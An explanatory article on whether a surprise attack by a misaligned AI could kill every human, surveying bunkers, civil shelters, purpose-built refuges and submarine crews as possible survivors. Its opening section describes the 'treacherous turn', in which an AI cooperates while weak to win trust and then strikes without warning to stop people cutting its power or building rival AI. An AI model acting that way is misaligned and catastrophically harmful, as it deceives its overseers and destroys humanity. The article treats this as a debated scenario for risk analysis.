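# Refuges, Bunkers and Isolated Populations: Could One Simultaneous Strike Reach Every Human?

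## What would a strike on all of humanity have to achieve?

A total simultaneous strike is a hypothetical attack that kills or disables every human at about the same moment, before anyone can react. The idea comes from the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) and human extinction. In some accounts, a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, removes humanity this way and then has the planet to itself. A common reply is that such an attack would always miss someone. An attacker would have to reach people in bunkers, on submarines, at Antarctic research stations, on islands several days' sail from the nearest port and in communities that avoid outsiders.

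How good that reply is depends on two questions. The first is whether a strike's coverage, the share of humanity it reaches, can ever be complete. The second is whether a few thousand or a few hundred thousand survivors would change the outcome, or whether the attacker would have won anyway. It is easy to answer one question and assume the other is settled.

### Why one blow and not a war

The story's element of surprise comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a "treacherous turn". An AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it grows more capable, so its developers trust it more. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning or provocation.

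In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that losing a conflict with a sufficiently capable system looks at least as deadly as a world in which everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". He offers this as a lower bound, because a very capable attacker might choose some other course but should do at least this well. He adds that if there are any survivors, people have solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue goals that humans can live with.

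The argument for a surprise attack, even by an AI that could presumably win a war, is that a partial attack would alert the survivors to their enemy and give them time to respond. They could scatter, bomb the data centres on which the AI runs, or cut their power. They could also build a rival AI, which proponents of the scenario regard as the most serious threat that people could still pose. The AI would lose very little by waiting, so a patient system would hold off until further delay could hardly improve its chances, and then act too fast for any response to matter. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) conclude that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots" in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

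Refuges depend on people having time to scatter. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that communities would inevitably isolate themselves in the face of a species-ending pandemic. Warning creates refuges because ports close, ships stay at sea, and people who own bunkers go into them. If a strike came without warning, refuges would protect only the people who happened to be inside on an ordinary day, so a shelter with ten thousand beds and one caretaker would contribute one survivor.

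Speed also has a disadvantage for the attacker. In a drawn-out campaign, the attacker can find and attack people it missed, whereas a strike that is over in a moment either kills everyone or leaves survivors who know what happened. Some scenarios therefore add a second stage. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, machines kill the survivors afterwards.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has raised another difficulty. Killing everyone at once might well doom the AI, because people run the power stations and make the specialised chips it needs. These chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with much of the know-how in the heads of engineers at a few firms. An AI could learn to do all of this before it struck, but it would have to practise to be confident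 in its skills, and an AI running its own chip factories and electricity grid would be hard to overlook.

That is a good argument against an early strike, but it is weaker against a late one, in an economy where people have already given most of this work to robots. It also assumes a prudent attacker. A system that overestimated its own abilities could kill everyone and then fail.

Informed people still disagree widely about this. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to read and argue for eight weeks. According to the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the median worried participant finished with an estimate of 20% for the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic with 0.12%. One main reason for the gap was disagreement over whether killing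 all living humans would stay difficult for an advanced AI.

### Four outcomes

"The end of humanity" can mean several things, and a strike could cause some of them without the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between people losing their lives, the capacity to run a civilisation, and control over the future. Forecasters often count a very small number of survivors as none, which in effect adds another category.

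**Human extinction** is the death of every human, so a catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of it while anyone remained alive. Extinction need not happen on the day of the strike. According to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the whole range of environments that people inhabit, and leave the remainder unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A dozen elderly survivors on an island would mean that humanity was not yet extinct, but they would die out without outside help or some remarkable technology.

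Near-extinction leaves a few people alive. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe, the question about AI and extinction also covered any fall in world population below 5,000. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) likewise uses "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans. Grouping the two outcomes is reasonable for measuring the scale of the killing, but a study of refuges needs to separate them, because 4,000 survivors who can sustain themselves would lead to a completely different future from no survivors at all.

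Sienicki and Sienicki define **civilisational collapse** as a "large and persistent decline" in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that keep global civilisation running. Very many people may survive it and may recover, even after centuries. Recovery would not have to reproduce today's institutions. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to set a numerical threshold. Forecasters who needed one for collapse without recovery have used world output below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million, either one lasting continuously for at least a million years.

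**Disempowerment** is the lasting loss of human control over the future, whether or not people survive. Any survivors might be numerous, healthy and rich. Disempowerment does not require an attack, because governments and firms could hand over one decision after another, each for sensible reasons, until they could not realistically take them back.

A strike that killed 99.99% of humanity would not cause extinction or even near-extinction, because hundreds of thousands of people would survive. But no state would be functioning, and if the AI still had working power stations, factories and data centres, it would control the future for as long as the survivors could not take that control away. If its aim was to stop people from interfering, it would have succeeded. Humanity may therefore lose even if it is true that an AI "could not kill everyone".

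The claim that an attacker's success would be lasting is open to doubt. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that permanence needs its own evidence, beyond evidence of terrible damage. Survivors who are powerless in the first year might no longer be powerless a century later, so anyone who argues that a strike would succeed despite leaving people alive has to explain what would keep the survivors powerless.

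### The arithmetic of survival

About 8.2 billion people are alive. Percentages that sound total leave surprising numbers of them.

| Share of humanity killed | People left alive | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million | Germany |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million | New York City |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | San Francisco |
| 99.999% | 82,000 | the crowd in a very large stadium |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | a small town |
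| 99.99994% | 4,900 | just under the tournament's threshold |
| 99.99999% | 820 | a village |

Vermeer makes the same calculation for a hypothetical disease that kills 99.99% of people and finds that more than 800,000 would survive. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a strike would have to kill more than about 99.99994% of humanity, or all but one person in every 1.64 million. A strike that missed a single village of 820 people would not cause immediate extinction, even though it had reached 99.99999% of humanity.

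A strike can fall short in two ways, by failing to reach people or by failing to kill those it reaches. If N is the population, c the coverage and k the share of the people reached who die, then

survivors = N × (1 − c × k).

A strike leaves no survivors only if c and k both equal one. With complete coverage (c = 1) and k at 99.99%, 820,000 people survive, as the table shows. If coverage is also only 99.99%, the two shortfalls add up and about 1.64 million survive. Refuges mostly lower c. Natural resistance, luck and medical care lower k, and they can save people who were nowhere near a refuge.

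The step from 99.99% to 99.9999% looks small in the table, but it means killing another 811,800 people. They would not be a random sample of humanity. Survivors of an attack that killed 9,999 people in every 10,000 are likely to be people the method was poorly suited to reach, perhaps because they were underground or very far from anyone else. An attacker's success with the first 99.99% is therefore poor evidence about the rest. A method could conceivably be so thorough that distance and shelter make no difference, but a high death toll would not be enough to show that.

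The number of survivors can also mislead, because it leaves out how far apart they are. Scattered across the world, 820,000 people would be much weaker than the same number living together in San Francisco. Spread evenly over every continent except Antarctica, they would come to about one person for every 165 square kilometres. Real survivors would cluster, which would help them, but the clusters might have no way of finding one another.

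### The places a strike might miss

A refuge is any place whose occupants are unusually likely to survive a global catastrophe, whether or not anybody built it for that purpose. Five kinds dominate the discussion:

- Bunkers are hardened shelters, usually underground, with stored supplies.
- Submarines carry crews who can stay under water for weeks or months and make their own oxygen and fresh water.
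- Polar stations house scientists and support staff, some of whom see no ship or aircraft for much of the Antarctic winter.
- Remote islands have small permanent populations, and some of these grow or catch a good part of their food.
- Uncontacted peoples live off their own land and need nothing from the outside world.

Isolated populations, such as polar crews, islanders and uncontacted peoples, have little or no regular contact with everyone else. Different kinds of refuge protect people in very different ways. A bunker's walls shield its occupants, but they depend on stored food that will eventually run out. An uncontacted community lacks that physical protection, but the failure of the world's farms and power grids would not interrupt its food supply.

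The study of refuges is fairly young. Jason Matheny in 2007 and the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 discussed refuges as a way to lower the risk of extinction, and in 2014 the philosopher Karim Jebari argued for permanently occupied underground refuges. In 2015, one volume of the journal *Futures* carried two papers on refuges, one by Nick Beckstead on how far they could help humanity recover and one by Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra on isolated refuges. Later work, listed on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Refuges*, moved from purpose-built shelters to places that already exist, with studies of submarines in 2017 and of islands in 2019 and 2020. Nuclear winter, pandemics and global catastrophe in general appear in the titles on that list, but an intelligent attacker does not. Yet the article directly before Beckstead's in the 2015 volume of *Futures* is Brundage (2015),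 *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book.

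## How many people could bunkers protect, and for how long?

### Civil shelters

Switzerland nominally has enough shelter space for its whole population. The country has about 370,000 shelters, according to *Shelters for the population*, a guide from the Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS). The smallest hold five people and the largest more than a thousand. Only about 5,000 are public, according to de Thier's *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running* (2026). The rest are private, typically reinforced-concrete basement rooms for five to fifty people.

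Switzerland began building the network in the 1960s and continued after the Cold War. In 2011, parliament was debating whether to give it up when the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan persuaded members to keep it, according to NPR's *Switzerland is a neutral nation but has more nuclear bunkers* (2026).

Finland has around 50,500 shelters with room for 4.8 million people, according to interior ministry figures in *Preparedness in their blood*, an article by the Norwegian safety regulator Havtil. Finnish law requires a shelter in any building with more than 1,200 square metres of floor space, so most shelters are in cities. Helsinki has about 900,000 places, which the City of Helsinki Rescue Department's *Civil defence* describes as enough for residents and visitors together. Rural areas and districts of detached houses usually have no shelters, according to the City of Espoo's *Civil defence*,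 and people there would take shelter inside their homes. Sweden has about 64,000 shelters for seven million people, according to *Good to know about civil defence shelters* by MCF, the country's civil defence agency.

| Country | Places | Share of residents | Time allowed for getting ready | Expected stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | over 9 million | over 100% | 5 days | hours to a few days at a time; weeks are technically possible |
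| Finland | 4.8 million | 80–85% | 72 hours | varies; one large Helsinki shelter has water for three weeks |
| Sweden | 7 million | about two-thirds | 48 hours | at least 3 days |

Poland, with 37.2 million people, has far less. Warsaw Business Journal's *Poland builds emergency shelters for 28,000* (2026) reports 28,287 places in proper shelters and simpler protective structures, enough for about 0.08% of the population. The fire service has also identified basements and garages with room for 23.6 million people, but these offer only temporary cover.

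Shelters in Switzerland, Finland and Sweden have places for about 21 million people, or a quarter of one per cent of humanity. If all of them were full and worked, far more people would survive than are needed to prevent immediate extinction.

The number that would work is less certain. A 2023 Finnish census found that 91% of shelters could withstand a conventional attack and 83% could also protect against gas or a nuclear emergency, according to Reuters' *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them*. A related government study of 245 inspection records, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2025), found that a few shelters were in too poor repair to be made ready within the legal limit of 72 hours, in one case because of a sewer valve.

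The Swiss defence department (DDPS)'s explanatory report on new shelter rules, *Modification de l’ordonnance sur la protection civile (ouvrages de protection)* (2025), calls for a clearer national picture of how many shelters have passed inspection and are in working order. Many public shelters still lack beds and toilets. Ventilation units and gas filters last about 40 years, and an inspector cannot tell by looking at a sealed filter whether it would still work. Under the new rules, in force since January 2026, if an inspection finds that a shelter is at least 40 years old, these parts must be replaced within five years. Inspections happen only every ten years, so the process can take up to 15 years.

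Shelter places are fairly cheap. According to the department, a Swiss shelter costs on average 1,400 francs more per place than an ordinary cellar of the same size. Ten thousand places would therefore add about 14 million francs to the cost of the cellars.

### Government bunkers and private shelters

Governments also have bunkers from which they hope to keep running the country during a war. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) lists nine countries with such "continuity of government" sites, among them the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. Outsiders can't give a reliable total, because much of the information is classified and some sites may still be secret. The United States had a secret bunker for members of Congress under the Greenbrier, a resort in West Virginia, but stopped using it after a journalist revealed it.

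Switzerland is more open about the bunkers for its civil authorities and civil protection teams. These have emergency generators, water tanks, kitchens and secure communications, which make them better suited to a long stay than a family cellar. About 800 are at least 40 years old, and the defence department expects the cantons to retire or repurpose roughly three-quarters of those. Renovating the remaining 200 or so will cost the federal government about 220 million francs. BABS's *Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten* (2025) spreads the work over 15 years from 2027.

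Beckstead's figures for private shelters come largely from the companies that sell them, and they are now out of date. Radius Engineering had built 1,100 shelters by 2010 and estimated that 10,000 people on three continents had access to one. It advertised models that would keep between 8 and 200 adults alive for six months to five years. Another American company, Vivos, had about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places in 2012. It had finished one shelter, in Indiana, and promised a year's food and a store of frozen sperm and eggs for repopulating the planet. If Vivos had filled all its planned places, the two companies' shelters would have served about 16,000 people.

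### Who would be inside?

In a total simultaneous strike, the time people need to reach and prepare a shelter matters more than the number of beds. Swiss shelter owners have five days to make their shelters usable. In Finland, Suomi.fi's *Preparedness in housing companies* explains that residents must prepare the shelter themselves once the rescue authorities give the order, starting by emptying their storage cages.

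A large, well-maintained public shelter also takes time to fill. The Merihaka bunker in Helsinki can take in 6,000 people in about 20 minutes, according to The National's *Finland prepares its bunkers designed for nuclear attack* (2022), and volunteers then need another 10 minutes to seal the doors. Finland's plans rely on military intelligence to give, with luck, 72 hours' notice of hostilities, which is a reasonable hope when the threat is an army that has to assemble near the border.

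According to the Swiss OFPP's *Stratégie globale concernant les ouvrages de protection* (2025), 29% of residents travel to a job outside their own municipality during the working week. OFPP calculates that people still spend about 90% of their time where they live, and considers this a good reason to keep shelters near homes. The figure is much less reassuring for a strike without warning, because nearly everyone at home would be outside the shelter. OFPP accepts that after a short warning some people working at home might not reach their shelter, especially in large cities. It wants to add simpler structures for commuters, perhaps in stations, garages and tunnels, which would protect against blast and debris but not against gas, germs or radiation.

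Some people are inside shelters on an ordinary day. Finns park, swim and play sport in them. The Swiss use theirs as wine cellars and saunas, and the authorities house some migrants in bunkers. But the doors are open during these uses. The City of Kokkola in Finland warns that a shelter protects only by its structure until someone activates it, because the ventilation and seals are not working. The structure would help against an explosion but do very little against anything in the air.

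The number of people whom bunkers would protect is therefore

places × share occupied at that moment × share closed and working.

If one in every 10,000 of those 21 million places were occupied, with the doors closed and clean air coming in, that would be about 2,100 people. The fraction is invented, and the true one could easily be ten times higher or lower. After a week's warning, most of the 21 million places might be filled.

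A permanently staffed bunker avoids much of this problem, but official descriptions can make a site sound more occupied than it is. OFPP wants Swiss command posts to be operational at all times, which means that the equipment must work, not that the posts are always staffed. Some military command centres have crews on duty around the clock, and these crews are the most likely bunker survivors of a surprise attack. Even they would need the right doors to be shut and the right filters to be running when it came. They are also there only for a shift, and their families and most of what they need to live are elsewhere.

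### What would run out?

Air is the first limit on how long a sealed bunker can protect people. A resting adult breathes out roughly 20 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. In a sealed room with three cubic metres of air per person, the concentration would rise by about 0.7 percentage points an hour, and everyone would be in danger within half a day. Civil shelters therefore draw air from outside. In the Swiss design, a fan pulls it through a valve that closes against blast and, when necessary, through a filter for radioactive, biological and chemical contamination. The fan keeps the pressure slightly higher indoors than outdoors, so air leaks outwards through any gaps. Larger shelters also have airlocks. This protection lasts only as long as the fan runs and the filter can remove the contaminants outside.

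How long a bunker must protect people depends on the threat. A cloud of gas disperses, but an engineered microbe might persist in soil and water. The extreme case would be a hypothetical mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise. A shelter against such an organism would need years of filtered air, a safe way to go in and out, and food that had never touched contaminated ground.

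Most civil shelters have no food. Beckstead cited a 2011 newspaper report that Swiss bunkers held enough for four and a half months, but that is no longer generally true, if it ever was. Swiss law has required bunk beds and dry toilets since 1987, and the official advice is for each household to keep a week's food to bring along. Residents may not cook on gas or alcohol stoves in a shelter, because the flames use up oxygen and produce steam that can't escape. Beckstead found that government and private shelters in general rarely had food for more than about a year.

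Water would often run out sooner. Switzerland recommends nine litres per person, which lasts three days at three litres a day. Merihaka had enough for three weeks. Some large Swiss shelters have their own water supply, but it usually depends on an electric pump.

The Sonnenberg bunker in Lucerne was designed in the 1970s for 20,000 people, a third of the city. Its diesel generators had fuel for two weeks, after which, a guide at the site told NPR, there would be no more food, water or power. The planners expected Switzerland to avoid a direct hit but suffer fallout from its neighbours' war, so two weeks underground seemed useful, and they did not expect the occupants to stay permanently.

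A person gives off about 100 watts of heat, so a full Sonnenberg would have had to get rid of two megawatts, plus the heat from lighting. In an ordinary shelter, ventilation carries much of this away. A refuge cut off from outside air would become too hot to live in unless it could move the heat into the surrounding rock, which conducts heat slowly and warms up.

Swiss engineers expect a shelter's concrete shell to last 80 to 100 years, but most of its equipment to last only 40. Spare parts can be hard to get even in peacetime. Swissinfo reported in 2023 that manufacturers no longer made ventilation units for the smallest private shelters. A group living underground for decades would have no suppliers, so it would need a workshop and people who could repair its fans, pumps and generators.

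The people in a bunker might also be the wrong mix to rebuild a population. Mount Weather, an American government bunker, was originally for men only. Civil shelters do better, since a block of flats will normally supply men, women and children, and perhaps a nurse and a plumber. A command crew is more likely to be in place when a strike comes, but its members were chosen to run a command centre.

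### Refuges for living in

A refuge that could survive a surprise attack and then operate without outside help would have to be a very different kind of building. Karim Jebari proposed "isolated, continuously manned and self-sufficient underground refuges", with enough people in them to continue the species. The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers often cannot predict how a system will fail, so they add barriers and keep its parts separate, in the hope that no single failure will destroy everything. Jebari wanted to protect humanity in the same way against catastrophes that nobody has thought of.

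Jebari's refuge would be permanently occupied, so its occupants wouldn't need warning to reach it, but living there would demand a lot of them. People in ordinary shelters put up with a few bad nights, whereas this community would have to live underground year after year, even in good times, on the small chance that everyone else dies.

In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) argue that a refuge should be self-sufficient and isolated from the catastrophe. It should always be occupied by enough people to repopulate the world, and hold what they would need to restart civilisation, such as seeds, tools and libraries. Secrecy would protect it from desperate outsiders. The three authors also want the refuge to be easy to reach, pleasant to live in and equipped to monitor the outside world.

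Some of these aims conflict. A secret refuge is hard for outsiders to reach, and rotating residents often enough to keep them happy makes a refuge harder to hide or isolate. Instruments for monitoring the surface need some connection to it. Designers would have to choose among these aims based on the threat they fear. Keeping the refuge occupied at all times would matter a great deal in a total simultaneous strike, when easy access would be almost useless.

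Baum and colleagues call surface independence the "gold standard" for refuges. A surface-independent refuge can keep its occupants alive without air, food, water or energy from the Earth's surface, and could be underground, under water or in space. Submarines already do this to a limited extent, though their crews have to bring their food. Swiss and Finnish civil shelters all fall far short because they draw in outside air.

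The simplest source of food for a surface-independent refuge is a stockpile. At about 0.6 kilograms of dry food a day each, 100 people would eat some 22 tonnes a year, so a store for several decades would take up much of the refuge. Growing plants would supply fresh food and improve the air, but they need light. Bringing in sunlight from the surface would compromise the refuge's isolation, and lamps need a lot of electricity. A person's diet supplies about 100 watts. If crops turned 1% of the electricity for their lamps into edible energy, each resident would need about 10 kilowatts of lighting. For 100 residents, that is a megawatt, almost all of which would end up as heat.

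This is why Baum and colleagues are interested in making food by chemical synthesis, which uses energy more efficiently than photosynthesis. The refuge would still need a reliable power source that does not depend on the sun or on fuel deliveries, presumably a nuclear reactor or geothermal heat, and people who could maintain the chemical plant.

They suggest using a network of pipes to spread the remaining heat through a larger volume of rock. It would be better still to build beside running groundwater, which carries heat away, or inside a glacier. A refuge in space would be even more isolated, but enormously expensive. Baum and colleagues would reduce the cost by attaching refuges to missions that governments or companies wanted to fly anyway, for science, prestige or profit.

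Interest in building something of this kind revived in 2022. Three people in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, formed a working group, drafted a plan part-time and sought a chief executive to carry it out. They expected refuges to help against a wide range of threats, but mainly those with no intelligent agent behind them. The government construction programmes of 2026 are much more conventional, and provide places to shelter during a war rather than places to live. Poland has 188 shelters and more than 2,000 simpler structures in planning, modernisation or construction, and Switzerland is replacing old filters.

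### Beckstead's test

Beckstead's paper is a sceptical review of the case for special refuges. Building one, he writes, is a bet on three things:

- A global catastrophe will happen.
- The people in the refuge will survive its initial effects.
- They will then have advantages that let them help civilisation recover when others could not do so without them.

If any of these fails, there is no special reason to fund the refuge. The case for funding it looks strongest if its occupants would be the only people left alive, because the whole future would then depend on them. Beckstead therefore searched the catastrophes that other writers had proposed for cases in which a refuge would hold the only survivors of a period of intense destruction.

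He found hardly any. Earthquakes and hurricanes kill too few people. Some disasters, including runaway AI in his view, would probably kill the people in refuges too. Others, such as a nearby supernova, would damage the environment for so long that waiting underground would not help. After an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, many people outside would survive the initial disaster, and the danger would come from hunger and social collapse. Refuges would then hold only a tiny part of the world's remaining people, food and skills.

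That left an engineered pandemic and the deliberate radioactive contamination of the whole planet, and Beckstead doubted both. A pandemic could not easily reach the more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. Contamination would probably not spread evenly enough to kill everyone on the surface. If it did, it might last for decades, in which case shelters with a year's food would only postpone their occupants' deaths.

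Jebari's appeal to unforeseen catastrophes did not persuade Beckstead. He grants that nobody can prove such a catastrophe impossible, but because refuges seem unsuited to nearly every disaster people have listed, he assumes they would be unsuited to most unknown ones too. That is a fair starting point but weak proof, because the list is short and made up of disasters that were easy to imagine, while a refuge for the unexpected is meant to cover the rest.

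His test is also about whether a refuge is worth building, so its results can mislead anyone who wants to know whether a strike could kill everyone. In several of his cases the refuge is unnecessary because people outside it survive too. That is a reason for a charity to fund something else, but it is good news for humanity. In a collapse of the modern world order, for instance, he thinks it extremely likely that more than one person in 10,000 would survive.

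A total simultaneous strike would reverse some of this reasoning, because an attacker trying to miss nobody would also target the many other survivors Beckstead counts on. If the strike reached the towns, the farms and most of the remote villages, the occupants of a closed refuge would be much more likely to be the only people left than after an asteroid or a famine. Beckstead's second condition is that they could survive such an enemy, and he is pessimistic about that.

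Defenders of refuges argue that they could be worth building even if people elsewhere would also survive. Baum and colleagues reason that countless future lives would be lost if a catastrophe ended civilisation, so even slightly better odds of civilisation surviving could justify a large investment. Beckstead accepts that this can make refuges attractive to people who value future generations highly, even if refuges are an expensive way to save lives today. He also concedes that a refuge might provide an isolated, well-organised group with food, tools and the right skills in one place, which scattered survivors would lack. He thinks this possibility deserves more analysis, but suspects that spending on biosecurity, nuclear security and emergency food production would do more good.

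## Could submarine crews outlast a catastrophe?

In a surprise attack, nearly everyone with a place in a bunker would be outside it. A submarine on patrol already has its crew aboard and its hatches shut, and very few people know where it is.

Nuclear-powered submarines matter most because their reactors run without air, while a diesel-electric submarine needs air for the engines that charge its batteries. The reactor's electricity also lets the crew make oxygen and fresh water from the sea. Seawater carries away the heat that would build up in a sealed bunker. The hull keeps out gas, germs and fallout, and can withstand a fairly close explosion. The submarine can also move if one part of the ocean becomes dangerous.

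Turchin and Green made the most detailed case for using submarines as refuges in their 2017 paper, *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*. They argue that submarines offer independence from the surface cheaply, because governments have already paid for them.

### What ends a patrol

A ballistic-missile submarine is meant to let its country retaliate even after a nuclear attack has destroyed its forces on land. The crew takes the boat to a patrol area, keeps quiet and listens for orders. Each American boat has two crews that take turns at sea. The nuclear-weapons analyst Hans Kristensen (2009), in *U.S. Strategic Submarine Patrols Continue at Near Cold War Tempo*, put a typical patrol at 60 to 90 days, not all of it submerged on station. In *US SSBN Patrols Steady, But Mysterious Reduction In Pacific In 2017*, Kristensen wrote that the US Navy designed its boats for 70-day patrols,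 but that technical faults sometimes cut these short.

Submarine patrols end because food runs low or something needs repair, and rarely because of fuel. An American Ohio-class boat refuels once in 42 years of service, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*.

HMS Vengeance returned to Scotland in November 2026 after 217 days submerged, a British record, with about 140 people aboard. Altman and Newdick (2026), in *This Is What Submarine HMS Vengeance Looks Like*, describe a hull caked in algae, dripping rust and missing some of its sound-absorbing tiles. The patrol ran at least a week over because the relief boat developed a problem and had to turn back. Such long patrols are partly due to slow repairs ashore. UK Defence Journal explained after a 205-day patrol earlier in the year that when one boat is stuck in a refit, the others have to stay out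 longer to cover for it.

Submarine crews can evidently endure much more than three months under water, which Turchin and Green believed was the longest known time. It is less clear that they can do so on the food they bring, as they would have to after a total simultaneous strike, when nobody would be resupplying them. Vanguard-class boats typically carry enough food for three to four months, according to Defence Industry Europe's *HMS Vanguard completes longest strategic deterrent patrol in Royal Navy history*. An earlier patrol of 204 days led to speculation that the crew had surfaced or taken on supplies in some undisclosed way.

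A strike would also catch crews at different points in their patrols, so some might have about three months of food left and others very little. If boats leave with 90 days' food and return when it is nearly gone, the average crew would have enough for about 45 days at full rations or 90 at half.

### How many people are under water?

About 150 nuclear submarines exist, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships*, compared with more than 400 in service or under construction in 1989. Turchin and Green start from a similar current total and guess that 35 to 70 are at sea at any moment, which would mean 3,500 to 7,000 people at 100 per boat. But in a table in their paper, they put 10 boats at sea, with about 1,000 people aboard, and they don't reconcile the two figures. The table may cover only ballistic-missile boats on patrol, but 10 would be low even for those, since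 the United States alone usually has eight to ten at sea.

Newer public figures allow a fleet-by-fleet estimate. The American missile boats are the easiest to count, and *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists 14. The United States also has 44 attack submarines, which gather intelligence and hunt enemy vessels. According to *Navy Readiness* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, an attack submarine and its crew spend 12 months training, six months deployed and one month standing down. After three or four such cycles, the boat goes into a shipyard for two to three years. An attack submarine on this schedule is deployed for 19% to 24% of its life, so about 9 to 11 of the 44 would be deployed on an average day.

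Other navies publish much less. Marine Insight counts 32 Chinese nuclear submarines in 2026 and 25 to 28 operational Russian ones. Britain, France and India had 22 between them in late 2019. Not all of these boats can sail, and *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about two of Russia's 13 ballistic-missile submarines are usually under repair. The table below assumes that a fifth to a third of non-American boats are at sea.

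| Fleet | Nuclear submarines | Probably at sea |
|---|---|---|
| United States, ballistic-missile | 14 | 8–10 |
| United States, attack | 44 | 9–11 |
| China | 32 | 6–11 |
| Russia | 25–28 | 5–9 |
| Britain, France and India | about 22 | 4–7 |
| Total | about 140 | 32–48 |

At 100 to 140 people per boat, that makes roughly 3,200 to 6,700 submariners at sea. Some would be on the surface or in a foreign port, so 3,000 to 6,000 under water is a reasonable guess. The total leaves out a few American boats of other types and all diesel-electric submarines. It may also grow, because South Korea plans to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s and North Korea is building one (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

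Submerged crews therefore make up about one in every two million people. If they were the only survivors, their number would be close to the forecasters' extinction threshold of 5,000, and they would be scattered over several oceans in 30 to 50 separate groups.

### Will the oceans stay opaque?

A submarine's best defence is concealment, and naval analysts disagree about how long it will remain effective. Some expect better sensors, uncrewed vehicles and faster data processing to make submarines gradually easier to find. Others reply that the sea is vast, noisy and changeable, that submarines are getting quieter too, and that people have been predicting this for decades. The US Navy is still relying heavily on concealment. Its 12 new Columbia-class missile submarines will be much quieter than the Ohio class, according to Kristensen and colleagues, and will cost nearly $130 billion.

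Outsiders can't settle this argument because the best evidence is secret. How much the argument matters depends on the kind of strike. If the threat spreads through the air, the attacker doesn't need to find the crew, and their protection is the sealed hull. If the attacker does need to find them, hiding helps only until their food runs out.

Turchin and Green do not expect submarines to help against a malicious superintelligence, which they treat as an "overkill" scenario, meaning that people in refuges would die too. They think submarines are more likely to help if a computer virus turned the world's robots and drones against people. Those machines would eventually run out of energy and replacement parts, and a submarine in deep, remote water might outlast them. They estimate a 1% to 10% chance that submarine refuges would save humanity, depending on the catastrophe.

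### From spare seeds to an underwater fleet

Today's submarines would be refuges only by accident. Turchin and Green set out a ladder of improvements, with rough costs:

| Option | Cost | People | Time without the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military submarines as they are | nothing | about 1,000 | 3–4 months |
| The same boats with seeds, books, tools, training and more women | $1–100 million | about 1,000 | 4 months |
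| One old submarine rebuilt as a refuge | about $1 billion | 100–300 | 6 months |
| One new purpose-built submarine | $2 billion | 200–500 | 2 years or more |
| One giant "ark" | $20 billion | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years |
| About ten purpose-built submarines | $100 billion | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more |
| The same fleet, with a stocked port island for each boat | $200 billion | 2,000–5,000 | 50 years |

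They favour the cheap options. A fleet that took decades to build might be obsolete before it was finished, and would compete for money with efforts to prevent catastrophes.

Their main example of a rebuilt submarine is an Ohio-class boat, which has a crew of 155 and can stay under water for three to six months. It was designed to carry 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each. Turchin and Green replace these with 1,416 tonnes of food and other supplies, and allow each person 5 kilograms a day:

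1,416,000 kg ÷ (155 people × 5 kg) ≈ 1,827 days, or five years.

This calculation considers only the food's weight, not the space it needs. A Trident II missile is about 13.6 metres long and 2.1 metres across, so it takes up about 47 cubic metres. Filled with dry rice, at about 0.8 tonnes per cubic metre, that space would hold less than 40 tonnes. Twenty-four such spaces would hold about 900 tonnes, enough for a little over three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the boats now carry only 20 missiles each, but a submarine used as a refuge could presumably store food in the other four tubes too.

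However, 5 kilograms a day is generous. Turchin and Green say 2 or 3 might be enough, and at 2.5 kilograms the 900 tonnes would last more than six years. The boat would probably need an overhaul before then, because they think a submarine can go five years at most without one in port. Marine growth and corrosion damage the hull, and machinery breaks. They suggest keeping the boat still to reduce wear, and carrying a large stock of spare parts and a 3D printer for metal. Yet in their table they give the rebuilt submarine only six months.

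Even five years looks optimistic given how much shipyard work these boats need in peacetime. GAO found that American public shipyards finished only about 11% of major attack-submarine overhauls on time in the ten years to 2025. In the second half of that period, the average overhaul took 809 days, even with dry docks, suppliers and trained workers available.

Some of the cost estimates also need updating. The first Columbia-class boat will cost about $16.1 billion, including design work for the whole class, and the second about $9 billion. A refuge wouldn't need missiles or the same degree of stealth, but the estimate of $2 billion for a new one now seems very low. The estimate of $100 billion for a fleet of ten is easier to believe.

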